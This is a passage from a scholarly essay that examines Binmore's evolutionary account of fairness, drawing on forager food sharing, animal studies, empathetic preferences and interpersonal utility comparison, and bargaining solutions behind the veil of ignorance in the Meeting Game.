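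If Adam instead pretends that he is equally likely to be himself or Eve, he values having no pact at 6 and equal sharing at 9. He therefore favours equal sharing, even though it would actually leave him 1.8 a day worse off than having no pact. Eve cannot enforce equal sharing on her own, because the worst she can do is keep her own food, and Adam would still average 10.8 if she did.

Binmore can accept all this, because in his theory people use the original position only to choose among arrangements that are already self-policing. Equal sharing isn't self-policing unless others back Eve up. The pact of one portion for three is self-policing if both are patient enough (Adam needs a δ of about 0.83), and so is a harsher one in which Eve gives up all four of her portions. Imagining themselves in each other's place could help Adam and Eve choose between these two pacts. So the argument still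 holds, but only for deals that leave both of them better off than no deal.

Even within that range, a simpler rule might do. In a comment published with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden gives the example of two drivers meeting at a crossroads. In his experience the first to arrive goes first, because everyone has learned to expect it. The rule is easy to learn and spreads by analogy to similar situations. People come to see breaches of it as unfair without considering any hypothetical bargain. Binmore agrees that most norms develop gradually in this way, but he thinks Rawls and Harsanyi noticed something real about fairness norms in particular. Binmore's evolutionary history shows at most that the original position could have developed, and so could a rule such as "whoever has food gives half".

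Binmore holds that people only behave as if they had bargained behind a veil, so he doesn't have to claim that early humans imagined an elaborate negotiation. But this also weakens his argument that insurance gave people the mental abilities needed for the original position, because people who don't imagine the bargaining don't need those abilities.

Some animals reach fair outcomes behind a real veil of ignorance. Female banded mongooses in the same group give birth on the same morning in a shared den, and apparently cannot tell whose pups are whose. In *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) gave half of the pregnant females in seven groups 50 grams of cooked egg a day. The fed mothers' pups weighed an estimated 165 grams at birth, compared with 142 grams for the unfed mothers' pups. But the fed mothers gave their extra care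 to the unfed mothers' pups, and the difference in weight had disappeared by the time the pups were independent.

Marshall and colleagues explain this with a model in which a mother in much better condition does best by raising the smaller pup if she doesn't know which one is hers. When female mongooses have clues to parentage, such as when one gives birth on a different day, they kill other mothers' pups. Their fairness depends on not knowing which pups are theirs, whereas the original position has to influence people who know who they are.

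### What foragers do

Binmore's evidence about humans comes mainly from peoples who still lived by hunting and gathering in the twentieth century, including Kalahari bushmen, African pygmies, Greenland Inuit and Australian Aborigines. By his account, anthropologists largely agree that these societies had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, on very equal terms. Because peoples so far apart lived in such similar ways, he infers that the disposition to live like this is probably part of human nature.

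Binmore doesn't idealise foragers, who hoard food in secret when they think they can get away with it. In some groups, Eve may grab part of Adam's food if she thinks he has too much, and he can do nothing about it if the others agree with her. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people soon give away a particularly fine tool so that nobody will think they are placing themselves above others. Ridicule and the threat of ostracism keep people sharing.

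Binmore relies for the insurance explanation on the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who wrote in 1940 about the Nuer of Sudan, who are cattle herders, that "it is scarcity and not sufficiency that makes people generous". Marshall Sahlins questioned whether foragers faced such scarcity, since recent foragers have more leisure than farm labourers or professors. Binmore answers that selection acts in the lean years, and that even in good years hunters come home with nothing on some days.

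David Erdal and Andrew Whiten surveyed more than a hundred studies and concluded that neither kinship nor reciprocity can explain all the sharing. They found that groups watched their members and restrained anyone who tried to take too much. Binmore replies that this is reciprocity too, since the person who punishes a cheat need not be the one who was cheated. This is a fair defense of the folk theorem, but it also means that we can learn little from the sharing about how people decide what is fair, because the same surveillance could sustain many different ways of dividing meat.

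Ślepowroński reports the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's finding that some individuals in these societies do strive for power, and that the rest hold them down through a "reverse dominance hierarchy". They warn and mock anyone who starts to accumulate power, then ostracise them and in the end even kill them. Equality that needs this much enforcement doesn't seem to come from an instinct for fairness alone. Binmore agrees that the urge to dominate survives alongside the urge to be fair. But if the weak get equal shares because they can gang up on the strong, their combined power may explain the result without the original position.

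Forager societies also differ more than Ślepowroński suggests in writing, with a citation to the anthropologist James Woodburn, that they all have much the same arrangement. Woodburn's egalitarian foragers had what he called immediate-return economies, in which people eat most of their food soon after they get it and own little that they could store or control. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America, who stored large amounts of salmon, had nobles and slaves. This difference fits Binmore's view that a social contract develops together with the economy. It also fits the explanation of food sharing as insurance, since stored food is another form of insurance. But it is evidence against treating equality among some foragers as a direct sign of human nature.

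### Were the first foragers like recent ones?

Binmore doubts that recent foragers are a good model for prehistoric ones. He suggests in his 2001 paper that when foraging could no longer feed a growing population, most people turned to farming. The remaining foragers were left with deserts and polar margins, where they developed ways of limiting births and suppressing leaders. He thinks they suppressed leaders because, in good years, an ambitious innovator could lead a band into a way of life that would kill it in a bad year. The band's opinion also became so powerful that it served as an external enforcer.

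Earlier bands had empty land around them, and anyone facing punishment could leave. Binmore concludes that food-sharing partners had to police each other in pairs, as he believes bats do. This makes a large difference to who gets what. In one of his examples, Adam is needier and Eve is the better hunter. If they quarrel over a kill in a recent band, the others confiscate it. In an early band, whoever made the kill keeps it. He uses a standard model of bargaining to work out the shares:

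| Adam and Eve are | Adam's share in a recent band | Adam's share in an early band |
|---|---|---|
| strangers | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| cousins | 6/11 | 1/6 |
| brother and sister | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The weaker hunter does far better when the whole band backs the agreement. Binmore also mentions nineteenth-century reports that some nomadic peoples of North America abandoned the old and infirm in hard times. His theory can accommodate these reports, since he expects people to come to see the powerless as less deserving.

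But the argument creates a difficulty for him, because his evidence for an inherited sense of fairness was the similarity among recent foragers. If these peoples suppress leaders and enforce sharing because they all had to adapt to harsh environments, this could explain much of the similarity.

Pairs also may not have been able to police themselves when it was so easy to leave, since a cheat who can find a new partner the next day loses very little. Recent work on vampire bats helps Binmore's case. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, put unfamiliar bats together and found that they groomed each other, at increasing rates, before either gave the other any food. Few pairs went on to share food. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by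 their initial interactions*, studied 26 pairs of unfamiliar bats and found that their first six hours together did not clearly predict which pairs would share food over the next ten months. If early humans were equally slow to trust strangers, losing an old partner would have been a serious punishment even when leaving was easy.

### Did fairness have any work to do?

This history raises again the dilemma that Seabright posed for Binmore. If early foragers watched each other closely enough to enforce sharing, they had no need for a sense of justice, and if they didn't watch that closely, cheats would have destroyed the sharing.

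Seabright rejects the idea that a band could have had enough surveillance to enforce sharing but too little contact to negotiate over it. This might have been possible if enforcement needed only one witness to each offence, while an agreement on the rules needed everyone. But he argues that a lone witness would punish an offender only if someone else was watching the witness, and that a band could agree on its rules at an occasional meeting.

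Binmore answered that fairness came before language, and he adds that people needed some way to coordinate before true language could develop. This supports his theory more than he claims. A band without language cannot hold a meeting about its rules. And if partners policed each other in pairs, the person who went hungry punished the cheat by keeping food they would otherwise have shared, so nobody had to watch the punisher. The solution that Seabright rejects therefore seems available for the early bands that Binmore describes, though not for recent ones.

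Adam could hide honey, which remains a problem for this evolutionary history, but he could hardly hide a large carcass. The history therefore works best for big game, and meat is the food foragers are best known for sharing.

Seabright thinks some people return kindness for kindness even when they don't benefit from it. If you fed me when I was hungry, I do you the most good by waiting until you are hungry, and to do that I have to put myself in your position and imagine what you want. He regards this as the beginning of a theory of justice. Binmore objects that this disposition to return kindness would benefit its owner only if others could reliably detect it, which he doubts. He allows that it could more plausibly have developed later from ordinary, self-interested reciprocity.

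Seabright's account has the advantage that people only have to guess what another person needs, not pretend to be that person. It explains why and when I should feed you, but it explains less about how much of the carcass you should get, which Binmore needs fairness to settle.

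## Empathetic preferences and comparing one person's utility with another's

Adam and Eve need a way to weigh his gains against hers when they settle how much of the carcass each of them gets. Binmore thinks they do this with empathetic preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another.

### Empathy, sympathy and empathetic preference

Empathy is the ability to see things from someone else's standpoint, and sympathy is caring about how that person fares. They often occur together, but not always. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall on a child who is about to fall down a well. A sympathetic onlooker wants the child to be safe, while an empathetic one imagines the child's fear but might still watch with indifference, or even enjoy it as a sadist would.

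Economists can easily model sympathy as part of a person's personal preferences. If Adam cares about Eve, his own utility goes up when she eats, and this shows in what he gives up for her. The weights that relatives put on each other's fitness under Hamilton's rule work in the same way.

In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore distinguishes empathetic preferences from personal ones. Adam has a personal preference if he would choose a fig leaf over an apple for himself. Someone who would rather be Adam with the fig leaf than Eve with the apple has an empathetic preference. Forming this preference takes empathy, because one has to know what the fig leaf means to Adam and what the apple means to Eve. It doesn't take sympathy, so a thoroughly selfish person could have the preference and give neither of them anything.

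The names for empathetic preferences are confusing. Kenneth Arrow and other economists called them "extended sympathy", although they don't involve caring about the other person, and philosophers now mostly call them "extended preferences".

### Why the veil makes them necessary

The foragers who insured each other against bad luck only had to compare their own good days with their own bad days, so each could use a single scale of utility. Behind the veil of ignorance, a single scale is no longer enough. Suppose Adam and Eve have nothing, and their personal utilities for an apple, a fig leaf or both are as follows.

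| | Nothing | Apple | Fig leaf | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's utility | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Eve's utility | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

As before, the numbers represent choices among lotteries. Adam's 6 for the fig leaf means he would be as happy with the fig leaf as with a 60% chance of getting both things and a 40% chance of nothing.

Now somebody finds a single apple. If Adam gets it, a person behind the veil has an even chance of being Adam with an apple or Eve with nothing. If Eve gets it, that person has an even chance of being Adam with nothing or Eve with an apple. To choose, this person has to compare Adam's gain of 4 with Eve's gain of 5. But both scales stop at 10 only for convenience, so the numbers don't show that Eve would gain more than Adam. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with Jeremy Bentham's remark that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears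 as add one person's happiness to another's.

Without empathetic preferences, people behind the veil could agree that an outcome is better if it is better for both Adam and Eve, but they could not judge outcomes where one gains and the other loses, which are the cases in which people need fairness. Binmore agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have hardly any content if nobody could compare different people's utilities.

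### From one observer's choices to an exchange rate

Harsanyi showed that consistent empathetic preferences have a simple structure. A hypothetical observer called Ruth, like his impartial observer, meets the von Neumann and Morgenstern conditions even when the prizes are things like "being Eve with an apple", so she has a utility number for each prize. Her utility from being Adam when x happens is v(Adam, x), and her utility from being Eve when x happens is v(Eve, x).

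Harsanyi also assumes that Ruth accepts other people's tastes. When she imagines being Adam, she ranks what could happen to him exactly as he does. Adam is indifferent between the fig leaf and a 60% chance of both things, so Ruth must be indifferent between being Adam with a fig leaf and a 60% chance of being Adam with both. On her scale, therefore, the fig leaf lies six tenths of the way from "Adam with nothing" to "Adam with both", just as it does on his. By the same reasoning the apple lies four tenths of the way up. Ruth's numbers for being Adam are simply Adam's own numbers with a different zero and a different unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The same goes for Eve, so

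v(Adam, x) = U × (Adam's utility for x) + k

v(Eve, x) = V × (Eve's utility for x) + m

where U and V are positive. One of Adam's units is worth U on Ruth's scale and one of Eve's is worth V, so one of Adam's units is worth U/V of Eve's. This ratio is the exchange rate.

Ruth has to answer only two questions to reveal it. She can choose the zero and unit of her own scale, so let being Adam with nothing count as 0 and being Adam with both things count as 20. The first question is what chance of being Adam with both things, and otherwise Adam with nothing, is as good to her as being Eve with nothing. Her answer is one in four, so being Eve with nothing counts as 5. The second question is what chance is as good to her as being Eve with both things. Her answer is three in four, so being Eve with both counts as 15. Adam's ten units span 20 points on her scale and Eve's ten units span 10, so U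 is 2 and V is 1. The constants k and m are 0 and 5.

Being Adam with a fig leaf is worth 2 × 6 = 12 to Ruth, and being Eve with an apple is worth 5 + 5 = 10. She therefore prefers being Adam with a fig leaf to being Eve with an apple, which is the empathetic preference in Binmore's example.

Binmore's social indices express the same exchange rate using reciprocals, with 1/U for Adam and 1/V for Eve. Only the ratio of the indices matters, so Ruth's indices of 1/2 and 1 can be written more conveniently as 1 for Adam and 2 for Eve. A person's index is the number of his or her units that equal one unit on the common scale, so two of Eve's units count for as much as one of Adam's. A utilitarian who uses Ruth's standard divides each person's gain by that person's index. The apple is then worth 4 if Adam gets it and 2.5 if Eve does, so the utilitarian gives it to Adam.

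The constant m is used to compare how well off people are, rather than how much they would gain. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes between these two comparisons. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert is asking who would gain more, and utilitarians need only this kind of comparison. A Rawlsian who wants to help the person with the lowest utility has to know who is better off. Ruth's 5 for being Eve with nothing means that she thinks Eve is better off than Adam when they both have nothing. Binmore's utilitarian and egalitarian solutions both work with gains, so they need the indices but not m.

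### Whose exchange rate is it?

So far the exchange rate is only Ruth's. Sam also chooses consistently and accepts Adam's and Eve's tastes, but he compares their lives differently.

| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Being Adam with nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Being Adam with a fig leaf | 12 | 6 |
| Being Adam with both | 20 | 10 |
| Being Eve with nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Being Eve with an apple | 10 | 10 |
| Being Eve with both | 15 | 20 |
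| Social indices (Adam, Eve) | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Sam would rather be Eve with an apple than Adam with a fig leaf. By his standard, the apple is worth 2 in Adam's hands and 5 in Eve's, so he would give it to Eve. Neither Ruth nor Sam is mistaken, because under Harsanyi's argument each person has their own standard for comparing utilities, which Binmore calls "intrapersonal", and nobody else has to share it.

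This matters because the original position has no outside observer, so Adam and Eve compare utilities themselves. Their bargain behind the veil has a simple description if they use the same standard, but Binmore knows of no neat way to describe what they would agree to if their standards differ.

Binmore cites a result by Aanund Hylland that rules out most ways of combining people's standards for comparing utility into one. It is related to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. *Aggregating extended preferences* finds a similar obstacle and recommends dropping Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Dropping it may suit a philosopher designing a procedure, but it doesn't explain how people who have never heard of any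 procedure manage to agree.

Harsanyi thought that there is one correct way to compare Adam's utility with Eve's, and that Ruth and Sam disagree only because they know too little. In his view, a person's utility depends on their resources and on the tastes that genes, upbringing and experience have produced. Psychological laws govern how these combine, and the laws are the same whoever thinks about them. He expected people to make their worst errors about those from very different cultures. He also argued that people behind a very thick veil would forget even their empathetic preferences and have to form new ones. They would all form the same ones, he held, because rational people in the same situation respond in the same way.

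Critics have found a gap in the argument from psychology. Broome's *Extended preferences* (1998) concludes that preferences of this kind cannot support comparisons of well-being, and Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) develops an example of his. Olga values learning and wants to be an academic, while Neil values a high salary and wants to be a banker. Even if each learns exactly what caused the other's tastes, Olga may still prefer being an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing to being a banker with a banker's. The causes that made her value learning still affect her when she includes them in the description of the lives she is comparing.

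A forum post on Daniel Hausman's article *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises his related objection. Psychological laws might let us predict which preferences a certain upbringing produces. But to compare two people, we would also need laws connecting their preferences with some common measure of how well they are doing, and there is no evidence for any such laws.

Binmore's own objection is more practical. Even if perfectly rational beings would all adopt the same empathetic preferences, ordinary people cannot work out what these would be and have no reason to swap them for the ones they already have. He compares Harsanyi's thick veil to asking someone to pole-vault without a pole. In Binmore's version, Adam and Eve keep the empathetic preferences they learned from their culture.

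He suggests that children learn this standard by copying how the people around them settle matters such as who washes how many dishes. They pick up a pattern of behaviour without being taught a rate of exchange, and their empathetic preferences are whatever preferences would explain that pattern. Over time, social evolution pushes everyone in a society towards the same standard, which depends heavily on bargaining power.

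For a descriptive theory, this is a better explanation of agreement than Harsanyi's, because it doesn't require that anyone be right about who gains more. But Binmore can't say, as Harsanyi could, that a society which counts a servant's hunger for very little has made an error, only that its standard differs from ours. If Ruth and Sam come from different societies, his theory contains no fair way to assign the apple until a common standard develops.

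Adam Smith's work suggests another route to agreement. He noticed that people enjoy finding that others share their feelings and are uneasy when others don't. The economist Robert Sugden argues that this "fellow-feeling" differs from both empathy and sympathy in economic models because it involves feelings rather than preferences. If he is right, people who live together may come to react alike to each other's troubles because doing so is pleasant. This would rival Binmore's explanation, since it could produce a shared sense of whose need is greater without anyone ranking one life against another.

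### Can anyone prefer to be someone else?

Adler doubts that Harsanyi's exercise makes sense. He imagines asking Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, whether she would rather have Cleopatra's life or Shakespeare's. Sue could have had a different job or husband, but arguably she could not have been born in the first century BC, since anyone born then would have been someone else. If so, she would have to rank two lives she could not possibly have had.

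In comparing the lives, Sue might leave out facts that could not have been true of her, but some of those facts may affect how good the lives were. She might treat the comparison as make-believe, but people's preferences about stories are a poor guide to what is good for anyone. Sue may find an addict's violent death more gripping than an accountant's long and contented marriage, and still prefer to be the accountant. Or she might pretend not to know who she is. Adler objects that she would then lack facts about herself that she needs to form a well-informed preference, such as whether her tastes came from indoctrination by her parents.

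Greaves and Lederman think this problem can be solved with an idea from the philosophy of belief. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He learned a fact about himself, as opposed to a fact about somebody called John Perry. Preferences, like beliefs, can have this first-person form. Sue can prefer being Cleopatra in this sense without thinking that the sentence "Sue Dean is Cleopatra" could be true. She also doesn't have to forget who she is, because people often prefer things that they know are not so. A sick woman, for example, can prefer to be well while knowing that she will not recover.

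This reply seems right, though Binmore could do without it. He holds only that people behave as if they had bargained behind a veil. If evolution and culture have led them to trade Eve's gains against Adam's at a steady rate, that rate exists whether or not the idea of being Eve is coherent. But he would lose part of his explanation of where the rate comes from, because that explanation relies on people treating others much as they treat their future selves.

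Adler also objects that empathetic preferences are no guide to well-being when people have them for the wrong reasons. For example, someone who believes strongly in punishment might prefer being the thief who goes to prison to being the thief who gets away with it, even though prison is worse for the thief.

Adler therefore proposes to replace empathy with sympathy. To decide whether Cleopatra would have been better off dying of a snakebite or spending her life in a Roman prison, Sue should ask which she would want for Cleopatra if she cared only about Cleopatra. This avoids both of his objections when there is only one person to consider. But Sue cannot care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare them, Adler asks her to judge directly who is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this gives up the original aim of basing comparisons of well-being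 on preferences.

Binmore doesn't need Adler's remedy because he isn't trying to measure well-being, but the thief is still a problem for him. He treats empathetic preferences as an input to people's decisions about what is fair. If those preferences already contain views about what thieves deserve, he is explaining fairness partly by people's existing ideas about fairness. Binmore can accept some of this, since on his account each generation learns its standard by watching the previous one settle disputes. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher would have to measure the standard separately from the judgements it is supposed to explain.

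### The trilemma, and what is left of it for Binmore

Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's preferences, and want to use empathetic preferences to compare one life with another. Greaves and Lederman's main argument is that every way of working out the details of this approach has an unacceptable result.

If observers can differ as much as Olga and Neil do, Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be an academic even if she had a banker's tastes. She would then no longer accept other people's preferences about their own lives, which Harsanyi's derivation requires her to do.

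This can lead to nonsense. Suppose Adam and Eve both prefer summer to winter. Suppose also that everyone, including Adam and Eve, would rather be Adam in winter than Eve in summer, and would rather be Eve in winter than Adam in summer. If we respect each person's own preferences and any that everyone shares, then Adam in summer is better off than Adam in winter, who is better off than Eve in summer, who is better off than Eve in winter, who is better off than Adam in summer. The comparisons run in a circle, which is possible only because people are overruling each other's tastes. Adam, for example, must think it better to be Eve in winter than Eve in summer, although Eve prefers summer.

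The philosopher can avoid the circle by insisting that a rational person never ranks two lives contrary to the facts about which is better. If people can still disagree wherever there is no such fact, two lives are comparable only when nobody disagrees about them. In a country of any size, somebody will disagree about almost everything. If even one person regarded education as a curse, we could not say that anyone is better off than someone else for having more of it.

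The philosopher can instead insist that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. Everybody then agrees, but the theory is circular, because it explains why a life is better by saying that rational people prefer it, and explains why people are rational by saying that they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who get their sums right.

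Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Binmore. He needs people in the same society to compare utilities at roughly the same exchange rate, which they could do even if there were no fact about whose life was better. He doesn't define well-being in terms of empathetic preferences, and he doesn't need to show that every rational person would share them.

But he does need them to accept each other's tastes, because otherwise there is no single exchange rate. Suppose Tess thinks Adam is foolish to want clothes more than food. On her scale, being Adam is worth 0 with nothing, 8 with a fig leaf, 12 with an apple and 20 with both. Adam's own numbers for the fig leaf and the apple are 6 and 4. So one of his units is worth 1⅓ of hers if it comes from a fig leaf and 3 if it comes from an apple. His social index therefore changes with what she is sharing out.

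Binmore builds his model on Harsanyi's result, which covers only observers who empathise completely. Many people are more like Tess and will often help a neighbour to eat properly but not to drink champagne, however much the neighbour prefers champagne. Binmore might answer that people in small groups share most of their tastes and rarely overrule each other. That is plausible for meat but less so for most of what people now argue about. The objection from incomplete empathy is the most serious one to his descriptive theory, and only evidence about how people compare each other's gains can settle it.

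### Does the exchange rate measure how much people care?

Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, repeats a long-standing criticism of Harsanyi that converting everyone's utility to a common scale makes the numbers uniform but doesn't show how strongly different people want things.

Harsanyi does define strength of preference for one person at a time. Suppose Adam holds a lottery ticket that gives him an even chance of nothing or a fig leaf. He can replace "nothing" with a fig leaf, which makes the ticket worth 6, or replace the fig leaf with both things, which makes it worth 5. He chooses the first, so by Harsanyi's definition his preference for a fig leaf over nothing is stronger than his preference for both things over a fig leaf.

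Adam's choices cannot show in the same way whether he wants the fig leaf more than Eve wants the apple. Of the two observers, Ruth and Sam, one counts Adam's units at twice the value of Eve's and the other at half, even though Adam's and Eve's preferences are the same in both columns of the table. The difference must come from the observers, so Gandjour is right that the exchange rate need not reflect how strongly Adam and Eve feel.

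This is a serious problem for a utilitarian who wants to know whether one person's gain makes up for another's loss. It doesn't undermine Binmore's description of how people reach agreement, because they need only a shared rate, just as two traders can use a currency without asking what money is really worth. But it does matter when he recommends the original position as a tool for reform. He says reformers have to work with the comparisons people actually make, rather than the ones they wish people made. In a society that cares little about its servants, a reformer following this advice will have to count the servants' gains at the low rate that society gives them.

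## What is agreed behind the veil, with and without an enforcer

Once Adam and Eve share a rate of exchange between his utility and hers, they can bargain behind the veil. Binmore's main example is the Meeting Game, which Ślepowroński reproduces from *Natural Justice*. Adam and Eve want to meet, and there are ten places where they could. If they can't agree on one, they stay at the status quo, in which they don't meet and Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2.

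| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4 | 34 | – | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 | 68 | 42 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12 | 32 | 384 | 50 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 51 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 504 | 52 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 576 | 54 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 600 | 56 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 576 | 58 |
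| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 52 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42 | −2 | – | 46 |

Adam would rather stay at home than go to location 1, and Eve feels the same about location 10. Both would rather meet at any of the other eight locations than not meet. They can also alternate between two locations, which gives them an average of the payoffs in those two rows. The feasible set is all the pairs of payoffs they can reach in these ways. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a status quo.

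### Three solutions

Let a and e be Adam's and Eve's payoffs from an agreement, a₀ and e₀ their payoffs in the status quo, and wₐ and wₑ their social indices. Binmore uses three rules to pick an outcome.

| Solution | Rule | Result when the indices are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Make (a − a₀) × (e − e₀) as large as possible | Location 7 (34, 22) |
| Utilitarian | Make a/wₐ + e/wₑ as large as possible | Location 8 (40, 18) |
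| Egalitarian | Choose the efficient outcome where (a − a₀)/wₐ = (e − e₀)/wₑ | Location 6 (28, 26) |

The Nash bargaining solution predicts what two equally powerful people would agree on if they bargained hard, face to face. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, insists that it has no ethical merit and should be judged only on whether it predicts correctly. The solution doesn't compare Adam's utility with Eve's. If we doubled all of Adam's utilities, the product would be 1,200 at location 7 and 1,152 at locations 6 and 8, so the couple would still meet at location 7. The egalitarian solution, however, would move from location 6 to location 4 unless we also doubled Adam's index to allow for the new units.

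John Nash gave a simple model of bargaining that leads to his solution. Adam and Eve simultaneously make one take-it-or-leave-it demand each. If the demands are compatible, both get what they demanded. Otherwise they keep the status quo. When they know exactly which demands are compatible, any efficient pair is an equilibrium and the model predicts very little, so Nash made them slightly unsure about which demands are compatible.

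Between locations 3 and 8, Eve loses two units for every three that Adam gains. If Adam pushes for three more units, he therefore adds about as much to the risk of getting nothing as Eve does by pushing for two more. At location 6, three more units would increase Adam's gain of 24 by 12.5%, while two more would increase Eve's gain of 24 by only 8.3%, so he has more reason to push. At location 7, Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20, so the same additions would increase both gains by 10%, and they have equal reason to push.

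Different negotiation rules would lead to different predictions. Hervé Moulin designed a game in which the players bid for the right to make a proposal and a referee then runs a lottery. It leads to a different solution, close to the one Gauthier favours. Binmore asks who appointed the referee and what makes the players obey the rules. Nash's own model raises a similar question, because a take-it-or-leave-it demand is a commitment, and Binmore holds that commitments need something to enforce them.

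The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions do depend on comparing utilities. With equal indices, the utilitarian solution is location 8, which has the largest total, and the egalitarian solution is location 6, where Adam and Eve gain the same amount. Binmore points out that Rawls's maximin rule also selects the egalitarian solution if we apply it to each person's gain divided by that person's index. The smaller of the two gains is 24 at location 6, compared with 20 at location 7 and 18 at location 5.

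### Which way the social index works

Suppose that Adam's index is 2 and Eve's is still 1, so one of her units counts as much as two of his. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010), a blog post on Binmore's book, uses this case to show that the two solutions respond differently. The weighted total is now highest at location 3, at 16/2 + 34 = 42, compared with 38 at location 8. The egalitarian solution requires Adam to gain twice as much as Eve, which happens between locations 7 and 8. They could achieve this by meeting at location 8 five days a week and at location 7 on the other two.

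| | Indices equal | Adam's index doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian payoffs (Adam, Eve) | 40, 18 | 16, 34 |
| Egalitarian payoffs (Adam, Eve) | 28, 26 | 38.3, 19.1 |

A larger index therefore hurts Adam under the utilitarian solution and helps him under the egalitarian one. Dividing his units by a larger number makes each count for less in the utilitarian sum, so maximizing the sum gives more to Eve. Under the egalitarian rule, the same division shrinks his gain on the common scale, so he needs more units to match Eve's gain.

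Ślepowroński reverses the effect, saying that a large index helps under the utilitarian solution and a small one helps under the egalitarian solution. He describes multiplying payoffs by the indices, and his statement would be correct for weights used that way. Binmore does multiply payoffs by weights in his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, but he divides payoffs by his social indices.

The choice between the two solutions can thus favour either person. Adam does better under the utilitarian solution when the indices are equal, and far better under the egalitarian one when his index is doubled. Binmore (1998) concludes in *Egalitarianism versus Utilitarianism* that utilitarians and egalitarians are wasting their time arguing about policy until they have settled how to compare utilities.

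The utilitarian solution can also change suddenly when society comes to regard Adam slightly differently. If his index is 1.4, the couple still meet at location 8, but at 1.6 they meet at location 3 and he loses 24 units. The egalitarian solution would shift only a little.

Ślepowroński objects that an outcome weighted like this may have little to do with equality of anything. He has a point, since most people would hesitate to call it egalitarian when Adam gains 34 and Eve 17. Binmore can only reply that they have gained equally by the standard their society uses.

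### Bargaining with an enforcer

In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore imagines an all-powerful and entirely benign philosopher-king who enforces whatever Adam and Eve agree in the fair conditions behind the veil. The king has nothing of his own to hand out.

Behind the veil, each party has an even chance of turning out to be Adam or Eve. If the indices are equal, each therefore values a location at half of Adam's payoff plus half of Eve's, which is 29 for location 8, 28 for location 7 and 27 for location 6. Both prefer location 8, so they agree on it. If the indices are unequal, they divide each payoff by its index before averaging. Half of a weighted sum is largest where the sum is largest, so they always choose the utilitarian solution.

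Harsanyi and Rawls had the parties choose a single arrangement, but Binmore also lets them agree to go to different places depending on who turns out to be whom. This gives them something to bargain over. For example, one party could propose location 9 if he turns out to be Adam and location 3 if he turns out to be Eve. He would then expect 39 and the other party only 12. But no such plan gives the two more than 58 in total, and they can reach 58 only by choosing location 8 in both cases. Since they are in identical positions, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 29 each, so they choose location 8, as before.

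When the veil lifts, one of them turns out to be Eve. She gets 18 at location 8 and would have had 26 at location 6, but the king makes her keep the agreement.

Harsanyi also had an argument for utilitarianism that uses no veil. He assumed a government that cares only about how well Adam and Eve do and whose choices among lotteries are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. If it tosses a coin to decide between two policies, it must value the toss at the average of the two policies' values. Adam's and Eve's expected utilities from the toss are also the averages of their utilities from the two policies. This pattern can hold for every lottery over policies, whatever its odds, only if the government's valuation is a weighted sum of Adam's and Eve's utilities.

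This argument is sound, but it leaves the government to choose the weights. Binmore calls the approach paternalistic. In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, he prefers to see the state as enforcing the laws that people would make for themselves in ideally fair circumstances. On this view, even the rate of exchange between Adam's utility and Eve's has to come from the people.

An enforcer may also enlarge the feasible set. The king could make Adam and Eve both play dove in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they could not do on their own. He doesn't enlarge the feasible set in the Meeting Game, because each of the eight acceptable locations is already an equilibrium. If Eve is going to one of them, Adam does best to go there too. The king's only role in this game is to make the person who ends up as Eve accept her luck.

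### Bargaining without one

Without the king, no one enforces Adam and Eve's agreement on location 8. An imaginary coin toss decides who is who, and the party who turns out to be Eve expects 18 from the agreement but would expect 29 from another toss. In the chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore asks why she wouldn't call for the coin to be tossed again. He considers this question fatal to the original position unless the parties stick to deals that are equally good for them whichever way the coin falls.

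Location 7 also fails this test. Eve gains 20 over the status quo there, but she would expect to gain 25 from a new toss. Location 6 passes because whoever is Adam and whoever is Eve each gain 24, and neither can improve on that by tossing again.

Other deals also pass the test. Not meeting gives both a gain of zero, so a new toss would change nothing. The parties could also agree that one will gain 28 and the other 18, regardless of who turns out to be Adam. Binmore rules these deals out by assuming that the parties bargain as equals behind the veil. The product of their gains is 576 at location 6, compared with 504 for the unequal deal and zero for not meeting, so they choose the egalitarian solution.

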